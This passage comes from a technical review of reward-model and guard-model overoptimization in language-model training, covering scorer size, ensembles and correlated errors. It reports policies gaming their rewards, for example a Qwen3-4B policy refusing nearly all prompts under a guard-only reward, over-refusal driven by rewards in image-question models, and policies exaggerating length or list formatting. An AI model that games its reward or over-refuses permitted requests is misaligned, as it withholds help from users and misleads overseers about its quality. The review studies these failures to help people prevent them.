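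Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reused the gold-scorer design with judges that write their verdicts as text. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to determine the better story in each pair. The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 pairs to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each proxy rated pairs of new stories from a policy, which was trained on those preferences through online DPO.

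Some proxy judges gave only an answer, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Larger answer-only judges produced better policies according to the gold judge, and the improvement continued past the policy's own size of 4 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that a scorer as large as the policy is large enough. Size had a less regular effect for judges that reasoned first.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out stories more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the peak was 961 under the answer-only judge and 803 under the reasoning judge. These are Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. Under the reasoning judge, the policy's rating had fallen to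 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge of the same size was rated 542 at that step, although that judge agreed with the gold judge on only 60% of held-out pairs, compared with 83% for the trained one.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a reasoning judge from partway through its training could produce a better policy than the finished, more accurate judge. This goes against the idea that accuracy on held-out comparisons determines robustness, at least across different judges and stages of training. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold labels, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning caused the result. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning produced judges whose mistakes were rarer but easier to exploit.

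The result depends on the gold judge, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs and may be less reliable on the stories the policies wrote. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The evidence for larger judges is fairly good within this one model family and task, but the ranking of the two training methods needs confirmation. *R-Align* reports a counterexample in which the policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge collapsed and the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge did not.

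### Known tricks against eight reward models

A developer can test a reward model for weaknesses without training a policy. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, did this with 1,203 pairs of responses, one good and one deliberately flawed. In 784 of the pairs, a language model had rewritten a good answer about law, policy or compliance to add a single flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat. The two responses were almost the same length, so a reward model couldn't tell them apart by length. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark.

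They tested eight reward models on 967 of these pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the good response. The last two columns come from the hard set of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark. The correct response refuses a harmful request in one column and answers a harmless request in the other. All scores are percentages.

| Reward model | Parameters | Flawed responses | Should refuse | Should answer |
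| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5 | 89.0 | 51.2 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.1 | 97.3 | 86.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8 | 97.5 | 79.2 |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0 | 88.6 | 60.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 billion | 71.8 | 91.9 | 57.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1 | 98.4 | 86.0 |
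| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9 | 95.7 | 51.8 |

The 20-billion-parameter model came third on flawed responses, behind models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It scored higher than each of these smaller models on six of the 13 types of flaw, lower on five and the same on two. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' statement that it did worse than the smaller models on most types. Its average was lower mainly because of pairs in which the flawed response answered a related but different question. It chose the good response in 67% of those pairs, compared with 81% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 92% for the 8-billion one.

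Size did help within the InternLM2 family, where the larger model scored almost 10 points higher than the smaller one. As with guard models, size predicted performance better within a family than across families. But the smaller InternLM2 did better on two types of flaw. On one of them, it scored the good response higher than the flawed one in 96% of pairs, compared with 79% for the larger model.

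Liu and colleagues also reduced these weaknesses without retraining the reward model. A reward model computes a score by taking the dot product of its internal state $h$ and a fixed vector $w$. For several types of flaw, they collected the response pairs that fooled the model and calculated the average difference in $h$ between the flawed and the good responses. They then subtracted more than the full component of $w$ along these directions. This reversed the component in all eight models, so features that had raised a flawed response's score now lowered it.

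The method raised accuracy by an average of 21 points on the types of flaw it targeted. The smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 653 correct pairs to 771 (calculated from the published percentages), nearly matching the 773 that the 20-billion-parameter model had before any correction. Some of the small model's weakness therefore came from which features its score used rather than from limits on what it could represent.

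But the correction used examples of the same flaws that were in the test. Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy, which would probably find other flaws. Their test measures how well a reward model recognizes known tricks, but overoptimization depends on whether a policy can find any trick that works, so a model could do well on all 13 types of flaw and still have an early peak.

### Refusals and harmless requests

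None of these studies tested rewards for harmful content separately. Gao and colleagues used general instructions, Raychev and colleagues used stories, and the Nvidia team mixed harmlessness with helpfulness and reported its results on other tasks. It's reasonable to expect the same causes in safety training, because a safety scorer also makes random errors and has to score unfamiliar text. It's unknown how much earlier the peak would come for a given reduction in the scorer's size.

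*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) provides the closest early evidence. When preference models of different sizes rated policies of different sizes, the larger preference models separated the policies' performance more clearly, and the paper concludes that they are more robust. This is only indirect evidence about where the peak would lie, because a scorer that separates finished policies clearly may still fail under further training.

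The Nvidia reward models also differed in their accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the wrong response in 9.5% of them, about one and a half times the 72-billion model's 6.1%. Most of the improvement came between 32 and 72 billion parameters. The 14-billion and 32-billion models had almost equal error rates, 8.4% and 8.2%.

An overall safety score can hide whether a scorer favors refusal too much or too little. In the table above, all eight reward models chose the correct response at least 88% of the time when it was a refusal, but when it was an answer, three were close to chance and one was below it. A policy trained against one of those four would get little useful feedback about over-refusal, and might get higher rewards by refusing harmless requests.

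Extra parameters did little to correct this weakness. The smaller InternLM2 model chose the answer over the refusal in 44.6% of these pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter version, which is eleven times larger, did so in only 51.8%. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model chose the answer in 86.0%.

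## What happens when a language model is trained against a small guard model?

Most of the evidence on overoptimization comes from reward models, whose scores have no upper limit. A guard model's safe/unsafe label usually gives a reward of at most 1, so the policy can't keep raising its reward by making its answers longer or more polished. Once the guard labels everything safe, the reward no longer changes the policy.

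The training signal fades well before that point. If the guard labels a share $q$ of the policy's responses unsafe, independently of one another, the share of eight-response groups with mixed labels, the only ones that still change the policy, is

$$1-(1-q)^8-q^8$$

The chance that a group of eight responses includes both safe and unsafe ones is 99% when half of all responses are unsafe, 34% when 5% are, and 8% when 1% are. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so nearly every group keeps changing the policy. DeepSeek's formula also divides by the standard deviation, so a group whose scores differ by hundredths changes the policy as much as one whose scores differ by whole points.

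A refusal, a vague warning and a useful harmless answer all receive the maximum reward of 1, so the maximum doesn't determine which of them the policy ends up writing. Suppose the guard labels every refusal safe but only 90% of careful answers, and the policy can't predict which careful answers the guard will flag. The average reward is then 1.0 for refusing and 0.9 for answering carefully. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), this small difference multiplies the odds of refusing rather than answering by about 22,000.

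In this example, the policy exploits the fact that the reward ignores helpfulness. The guard correctly classifies refusals as safe, and even a perfect scorer would give them the highest score. A larger guard would reduce the incentive to refuse only if it wrongly flagged fewer careful answers.

### The Qwen3-4B experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training run that had this result. The run trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that can reason before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode). The guard also had 4 billion parameters and was nearly as accurate on benchmarks as the 8-billion-parameter version. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes plainly harmful requests and requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The Qwen Team filtered out prompts whose trial responses all earned the same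 reward, which left 13,700 training examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode, all of them harmful requests.

The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if both the reasoning and the answer were safe, and 0 if either was unsafe or controversial.

The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score $h$ from a reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, and a penalty for refusing:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

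The guard's output determined which case applied. In an invented group of four responses, one is unsafe (−10), one is a refusal (−5), one is safe but vague (−1) and one is safe and useful (2). DeepSeek's formula gives them advantages of −1.44, −0.33, +0.56 and +1.22, so training makes the refusal less likely. If the other three responses are all unsafe, the refusal's advantage is +1.73. The hybrid reward thus encourages refusal when the policy's other responses are unsafe and discourages it when the policy also produces harmless answers.

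The team tested the trained policies on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Two models other than Qwen3Guard rated safety, because a policy may learn to score well with the guard that supplies its reward without becoming safer. These were Qwen3-235B-Instruct, used as a prompted judge, and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard, which also counted refusals. ArenaHard-v2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to difficult user requests, and GPQA tests scientific knowledge. All figures are percentages.

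| Mode and reward | Safe, 235B judge | Safe, WildGuard | Refusals | ArenaHard-v2 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
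| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. If WildGuard's two rates cover the same prompts, at least four fifths of the policy's safe responses in non-thinking mode were not refusals before training, and training replaced nearly all of those with refusals.

The refusal rate is harder to interpret as over-refusal, because the technical report doesn't specify whether it includes the harmless prompts. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the non-thinking policy refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones (64%). If it covers only the harmful ones, it doesn't measure over-refusal. The policy still answered ordinary questions, since its math and programming scores hardly changed and its ArenaHard-v2 score fell by only one or two points. Any over-refusal was probably concentrated on prompts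 that resembled the training data.

The hybrid reward brought refusals below their starting rate, even though most of the test prompts were harmful. The policy must have learned to respond to many harmful requests with something other than a refusal, such as general information or a warning. But safety fell from 99.7% to 86.5% in non-thinking mode, as scored by the larger judge. Part of this drop may come from the guard's third label, "controversial", because the hybrid formula penalizes "unsafe" responses and the technical report doesn't specify whether that includes controversial ones.

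The hybrid reward also reintroduces an unbounded score, and with it the risk of overoptimization. ArenaHard-v2 scores rose, which suggests that the helpfulness score was still a useful guide when training stopped. But the GPQA score fell by 4.7 points in thinking mode, more than one would expect from the Qwen Team's statement that the policy "retains high general capability."

### Disagreement about the remaining harm

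The two evaluators disagree much more about the hybrid policies than about the guard-only ones. The table gives the share of responses that each evaluator labels unsafe, calculated from the results above.

| Policy | WildGuard | 235B judge | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-thinking, before training | 35.3% | 52.5% | 17.2 | 1.5 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 1.9% | 13.5% | 11.6 | 7.1 |
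| Thinking, before training | 41.0% | 56.2% | 15.2 | 1.4 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 2.6% | 16.6% | 14.0 | 6.4 |

In both modes, the gap between WildGuard's and the larger judge's harmful-response rates narrowed, but the ratio between them grew. In non-thinking mode, a developer who used only WildGuard would conclude that training had cut harmful responses by 95%, while the larger judge's labels show a 74% cut. If the judge's labels are correct, WildGuard's recall on the policy's responses was at most 67% before training (35.3 out of 52.5) and at most 14% afterwards (1.9 out of 13.5). A small evaluator can therefore seriously understate the remaining harm, even if it wasn't used in training.

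This could happen without the policy exploiting its reward. If the judge flags everything WildGuard flags, plus some milder responses, then the share flagged by both fell from 35.3% before training to 1.9% after, while the share flagged only by the judge fell from 17.2% to 11.6%. The clearly harmful responses almost disappeared, but the share of milder ones fell by only about a third. A guard with roughly WildGuard's standards would produce this pattern because it wouldn't penalize the milder responses, even if the policy learned nothing about the guard's mistakes.

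Stronger evidence of exploitation would be an increase in the kind of harm the guard misses. In non-thinking mode, the share of responses that the judge labeled unsafe and WildGuard labeled safe fell from at least 17.2% before training to at most 13.5% afterwards. In thinking mode, it was at least 15.2% before and at most 16.6% afterwards, so it could have risen or fallen. WildGuard also didn't supply the reward, so testing whether the policy exploited Qwen3Guard would require Qwen3Guard's labels for the same responses and a more reliable set of labels to compare them with.

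The larger judge may not be reliable enough for that. It flagged only 0.3% of the guard-only policy's responses, but nearly all of that policy's responses were refusals, which are easy to judge. The hybrid policy's responses engage with harmful requests, so harmless ones are easier to mistake for harmful ones. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the guard with the highest F1 on responses wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. If the judge had a similar error rate here, false alarms alone could account for the 13.5%. The judge also comes from the same developer as the policy and the guard, so the three may make some of the same mistakes. People would have to label a sample of the responses to find out how much harm remained.

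*REFLECTOR* (2026) reports a similar disagreement after a different kind of safety training. Four judges rated the same saved responses to indirect jailbreaks, which are attacks that disguise a harmful request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rated 5.4% of the responses unsafe, and gpt-oss-20B rated 2.6% unsafe. The figure was 1.7% for a 7-billion-parameter judge based on Qwen2.5 and 0.9% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The two gpt-oss models belong to one family, so the twofold difference between them is the best evidence here that size matters. Other differences matter too, since the Llama model gave the lowest figure despite being slightly larger than the Qwen-based judge. A developer comparing two trained policies should use the same judge for both, because changing the judge can change the measured rate of unsafe responses by a factor of six.

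Feng, Zang and colleagues found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that guard models, generally the smaller ones within a family, can also mistake signs of refusal for safety.

### Rewards that favor refusal

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied over-refusal in models that answer questions about images. The policy had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Simple rules supplied the reward, which recognized refusals by phrases such as "I cannot". The researchers deliberately made the first version favor refusal:

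| Kind of prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A policy that can always distinguish risky prompts from harmless ones gets no benefit from refusing the harmless ones. When it is uncertain, and a prompt is risky with probability $p$, refusing gives a higher average reward if $6p > 3(1-p)$, that is, if $p$ is above one third. In the main training set, 234 of the 649 prompts (36%) were risky, so a policy that ignored every image would do slightly better by refusing everything than by answering everything. The rules also subtracted 0.01 per word, which further favors short refusals. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, refusing gives a higher average reward when $p$ is above about 23%.

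Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL policies with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged whether each response exploited the reward, for example by refusing unnecessarily or using a generic template. The second reward removed the bonus for refusing ambiguous prompts and gave credit for words that matched a reference answer. The table shows the share of responses to 320 unambiguous test prompts that the judge classified as exploiting the reward.

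| Policy's parameters | First reward | Second reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger policies exploited the rewards less, perhaps because they were better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. With the first reward, adding ambiguous prompts to training and testing raised the 2-billion-parameter policy's rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. The judge also compared each policy's responses with those it wrote before reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, 54.9% of responses were worse under the first reward and 26.4% under the second, although average quality rose slightly under the second.

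Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures. In several runs, exploitation was more common among the responses whose reward had risen than among all responses. This doesn't establish that the failures were new, because the earlier responses to the same prompts may have had the same faults. For example, a policy that had always refused a prompt could raise its reward by refusing in fewer words. Comparing quality before and after training gives better evidence, since it shows directly that many responses became worse.

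A third reward gave extra credit for naming objects in the image and penalized unsupported words. Exploitation was 2 to 3 points higher than with the second reward at every policy size, probably because a policy can name objects without using them to answer the question. In a separate test on charts, the 235-billion-parameter model checked whether the answer relied on the image, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the different results to the more reliable checker, but the task also changed.

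The study clearly shows that a policy will learn to refuse when refusal is rewarded. It is weaker evidence about guard models, because the safety rewards came from rules and the researchers chose reward values that encouraged refusal. They also varied the size of the policy, and the study doesn't show how a larger scorer would have changed the results.

Training with a safe/unsafe reward can avoid blanket refusal if the reward also requires answers to harmless prompts. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, with labels from Qwen3Guard. Any safe response to a harmful prompt earned 1, while a response to a harmless prompt had to be safe and answer the question to earn 1. All other responses earned 0, so a model that refused everything would get only half the available reward.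 The training used no KL penalty.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, safety on WildJailbreak rose from 48–56% to 71–88%, and the policies still answered 91–99% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The full method, which also trains the policy to recover from its own unsafe reasoning, raised safety to 91–95%, and the policies answered more than 96% of the harmless questions. The harmless prompts used in training probably explain much of the difference from the Qwen Team's guard-only result, though the policies and other training settings also differed. Llama Guard 3 rated the safety of the final responses. In Karne's main comparison, it missed most of the harmful requests that the target model answered, so these figures may overstate safety.

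This kind of reward requires the developer to know which training prompts are harmless. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also treats harmless prompts separately, and averages the scores of an 8-billion-parameter helpfulness reward model and a prompted judge that discourages refusals.

### The same policy with different guards

To measure the effect of a guard's size, researchers would have to train the same policy on the same prompts with guards of different sizes from one family. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) comes closest. It reports training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy separately against three guards, but the guards came from different families.

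Ball and Haupt also replaced the usual reward with the distance between the guard's probability $t$ and its threshold, $|t-0.5|$. They chose this because deployed guards often filter a model's responses and make the most mistakes near the threshold. A clearly unsafe response gets the same reward as a clearly safe one, because the filter can reliably block it. GPT-4.1 then scored the policy and its filter together, with blocked responses receiving the lowest score for helpfulness and the best for harmlessness.

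| Guard | Parameters | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmfulness, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 2.72 and 2.75 | 0.19 and 0.03 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 2.99 and 2.10 | 0.46 and 0.11 |
| Granite Guardian HAP | 125 million | 3.02 and 2.71 | 0.50 and 0.14 |

Training with either smaller guard reduced helpfulness substantially and left more harm than training with the largest one. Ball and Haupt suggest that a guard needs a minimum level of ability for their method to work. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since training with the 2-billion-parameter guard reduced helpfulness almost three times as much as training with the 125-million-parameter one. The smallest guard is a classifier for toxic language, a narrower task than recognizing harmful advice. The policy was the same before training, but its scores differed because each guard blocked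 different responses. Harmfulness started higher with the smaller guards, which partly explains why it fell more.

A large guard didn't prevent over-refusal when the policy was very small. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter guard alone came to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. When Ball and Haupt added a reward model for helpfulness, the policy's overall helpfulness rose by 0.13 instead of falling by 0.73. Policies with 7, 9 and 14 billion parameters didn't collapse in this way when trained against the same guard alone.

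*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an older OpenAI paper, varied the scorer's size while keeping the policy the same, but it used prompted language models as graders instead of guard models. As the grader grew, the policy's safety stayed about constant and it refused fewer harmless requests. With small graders, the policy mainly learned to refuse. One would expect this if small graders wrongly penalized more harmless answers, because each wrong penalty makes refusing more rewarding by comparison. If guard models have the same effect, a developer who switches to a smaller one could see no change in safety scores and would have to test the policy on harmless requests to notice the extra refusals.

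## Can several small scorers replace one large scorer?

A developer who can't afford to run a large scorer throughout training can run several small ones and combine their outputs into one reward. If the small scorers make different mistakes, a response that one of them wrongly scores highly should still get low scores from the others.

An ensemble of five 0.6-billion-parameter scorers uses less than half as many operations as one 8-billion-parameter scorer, and takes up 6 GB of memory instead of 16. The developer has to fine-tune five models, but can use the same labels for all of them. Whether the ensemble can replace the large scorer depends mainly on how often its members make the same mistake.

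### Rules for combining scores

The obvious rule is to take the mean of the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. For $k$ scorers with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the three rules are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

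In an invented example, five scorers rate two responses, and one scorer greatly overrates response B.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Response B | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 3.3 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The mean favors B because a single large error is enough to raise it. The other two rules favor A. The minimum works as long as at least one scorer doesn't overrate the response, but if one scorer underrates a good response, that low score becomes the reward.

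Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores requires a common scale, but the scores have no fixed zero, so each model can add its own constant to every score for a given prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, its score will nearly always be the minimum. The constants don't change how the mean ranks the responses, because they shift every response's mean equally. Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r))^2$, which keeps each pair's scores centered near zero. Guard models don't need this correction because they are trained on individually labeled examples.

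### The effect of correlated errors

Suppose each scorer's error $e_i$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scorers' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $k^2$. There are $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

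Adding scorers shrinks the second term but not the first. With $\rho = 0.5$, five scorers leave 60% of the variance, and adding more can't bring it below 50%.

The table shows how this affects optimization, using the earlier example of selection on noise, in which a single scorer's error has the same variance as the gold reward. Such a scorer ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and half of the apparent gain from selecting high scores is real.

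| Correlation $\rho$ | Variance left, five scorers | Variance left, unlimited scorers | Pairs ranked correctly, five scorers | Real share of the gain, five scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 87% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 25% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% | 76% | 52% |

With a correlation of 0.5, combining five small scorers raises accuracy from 75% to 79%, and combining an unlimited number would raise it only to 80%. A larger scorer with 85% accuracy would therefore beat any number of these small ones.

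Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used an old formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent scorers an ensemble is equivalent to. The formula is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of scorers and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In a test with reward models from three families, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent scorers. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

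The true correlation between the scorers' errors may be lower than the measured one. Afrin and Shihab measured each scorer's error as the difference between its score and a reference model's score. The reference model also makes mistakes, and these enter every scorer's measured error, so they look like errors the scorers share. If the scorers' errors were independent and the reference model's error had the same variance as theirs, the measured correlation would still be 0.5.

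Correlated errors are also hard to detect from inside the ensemble. Suppose each scorer's error has a part $c$ that all the scorers share and an independent part $u_i$ of its own. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The third combination rule penalizes disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores for one response. This variance doesn't contain $c$. If all five scorers overrate a confident tone by two points, the variance stays the same, so the rule imposes no extra penalty. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the ensemble's scores alone can reveal a shared error, because a better response could have produced the same scores. To detect such an error, the developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human labels.

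They also derived an upper limit on how far the best of $K$ responses can be overrated on average:

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\log K}$$

This assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution and leaves out any constant shared by all responses to a prompt. With five scorers and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 77% of that for one scorer. Selecting from about 100 responses with the ensemble then has the same limit as selecting from 16 with one scorer.

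### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues ran an early test of whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models, using the gold-scorer design from Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment. The gold scorer was a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold scorer's labels, because human annotators disagree at least that often. Each ensemble contained five reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

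With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to 30% with correct labels and up to 75% with noisy labels. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case. Ensembles that used the mean score overoptimized with noisy labels, but their final gold reward was still well above that of a single proxy.

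In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced its gold reward.

The mean rule fails when the policy moves towards responses that some of the scorers overrate. This happened in training with noisy labels, where the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only by about 20% under the variance penalty.

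Coste and colleagues found that a proxy's validation loss didn't predict how robust it was to optimization. Best-of-n did not overoptimize the proxy with the highest loss, but it did overoptimize others with lower losses. A developer therefore can't be confident of picking the most robust of five proxies in advance, which is a reason to use all five.

This experiment probably makes ensembles look better than they are. The gold scorer supplied the labels and also served as the ground truth, and the researchers reversed labels at random, so the proxies had no systematic labeling mistakes to learn. A large scorer that labels data for real safety training does make systematic mistakes, and all five proxies could learn them.

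Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used real preference data instead. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

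The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but they differed under optimization. When two of the 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they didn't. Models with the same pretraining are thus more likely to overrate the same response.

The researchers used a still larger T5 reward model to measure how often the summary chosen from 64 scored above an ordinary one from the starting policy. This win rate was 85.3% when a single 3-billion-parameter model chose the summary, 87.3% when the choice used the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning, and 90.0% when the five had different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was clearest with single models. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining, it occurred only at the smallest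 size.

That evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ratings from Google's PaLM 2, a prompted judge that was not trained on those preferences, showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's scores did. PaLM 2 still rated the ensembles higher than single models.

The combination rule made little difference in these tests, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues' result for noisy labels was less favorable to the mean, perhaps because they selected from up to 12,500 responses instead of 64. Afrin and Shihab also found no rule clearly better than the mean when five reward models each scored 32 answers per math problem. The mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the two cautious rules for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. About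 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule missed most of the problems it could have gotten right.

### Five small models against one larger one

Eisenstein and colleagues' results can also be used to compare several small scorers directly with one large one, although they don't make this comparison themselves. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 conversational replies. Each ensemble averages the scores of its members, which have different pretraining.

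| Scorer | Total parameters | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One with 220 million | 0.22 billion | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Five with 220 million | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One with 770 million | 0.77 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five with 770 million | 3.85 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One with 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with 3 billion | 15 billion | 90.0% | 81.6% |

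Five 770-million-parameter models together do about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on conversations. But they have more parameters in total, so replacing the larger model with them would take about 28% more operations.

An ensemble of small models saves computation only when the large model is much larger than each of them. A 3-billion-parameter model is about 14 times as large as a 220-million-parameter one, close to the ratio between guards with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Five of the 220-million-parameter models together use a little over a third of the 3-billion-parameter model's operations. But they close only a fifth of the gap in win rate between one small model and the large one on summaries, and about half of it on conversations.

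The results were similar in reinforcement learning. With each scorer at its best KL penalty, the evaluator's average reward on summaries was 2.04 for five 770-million-parameter models and 1.73 for one 3-billion-parameter model. On conversations, the rewards were almost equal, at 2.29 and 2.32. Five 220-million-parameter models reached only −0.34 on summaries and 1.75 on conversations. Small differences in reward mean little because the policies had moved different distances from the starting policy. Still, the smallest models were clearly too weak to replace the largest.

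The gap between small and large scorers may be narrower for modern guard models. The smallest Qwen3Guard is within two F1 points of the largest on English responses, whereas the T5 models' accuracy on summary comparisons rose from 65.8% to 71.4% between the smallest and the largest. When the small scorer is already close to the large one, an ensemble has less performance to recover and the developer has less need of it.

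### Errors that every scorer makes

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. They trained policies against ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining and looked for changes in the policies' text.

After training against the ensemble, the policy began to write lists in conversations. About half of its responses had the list format the researchers searched for, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. In that data, the format was no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. The policy learned the same habit when trained against any one of three of the five ensemble members alone.

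When the policy learned to summarize Reddit posts, its summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the posts became about twice as long. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

The third task is more like safety training. The reward models rated whether a summary was consistent with a news article, and the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, just as a refusal has little chance of being harmful. Ensembles gave only a small improvement, and varying the pretraining hardly helped. The researchers suggest that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy.

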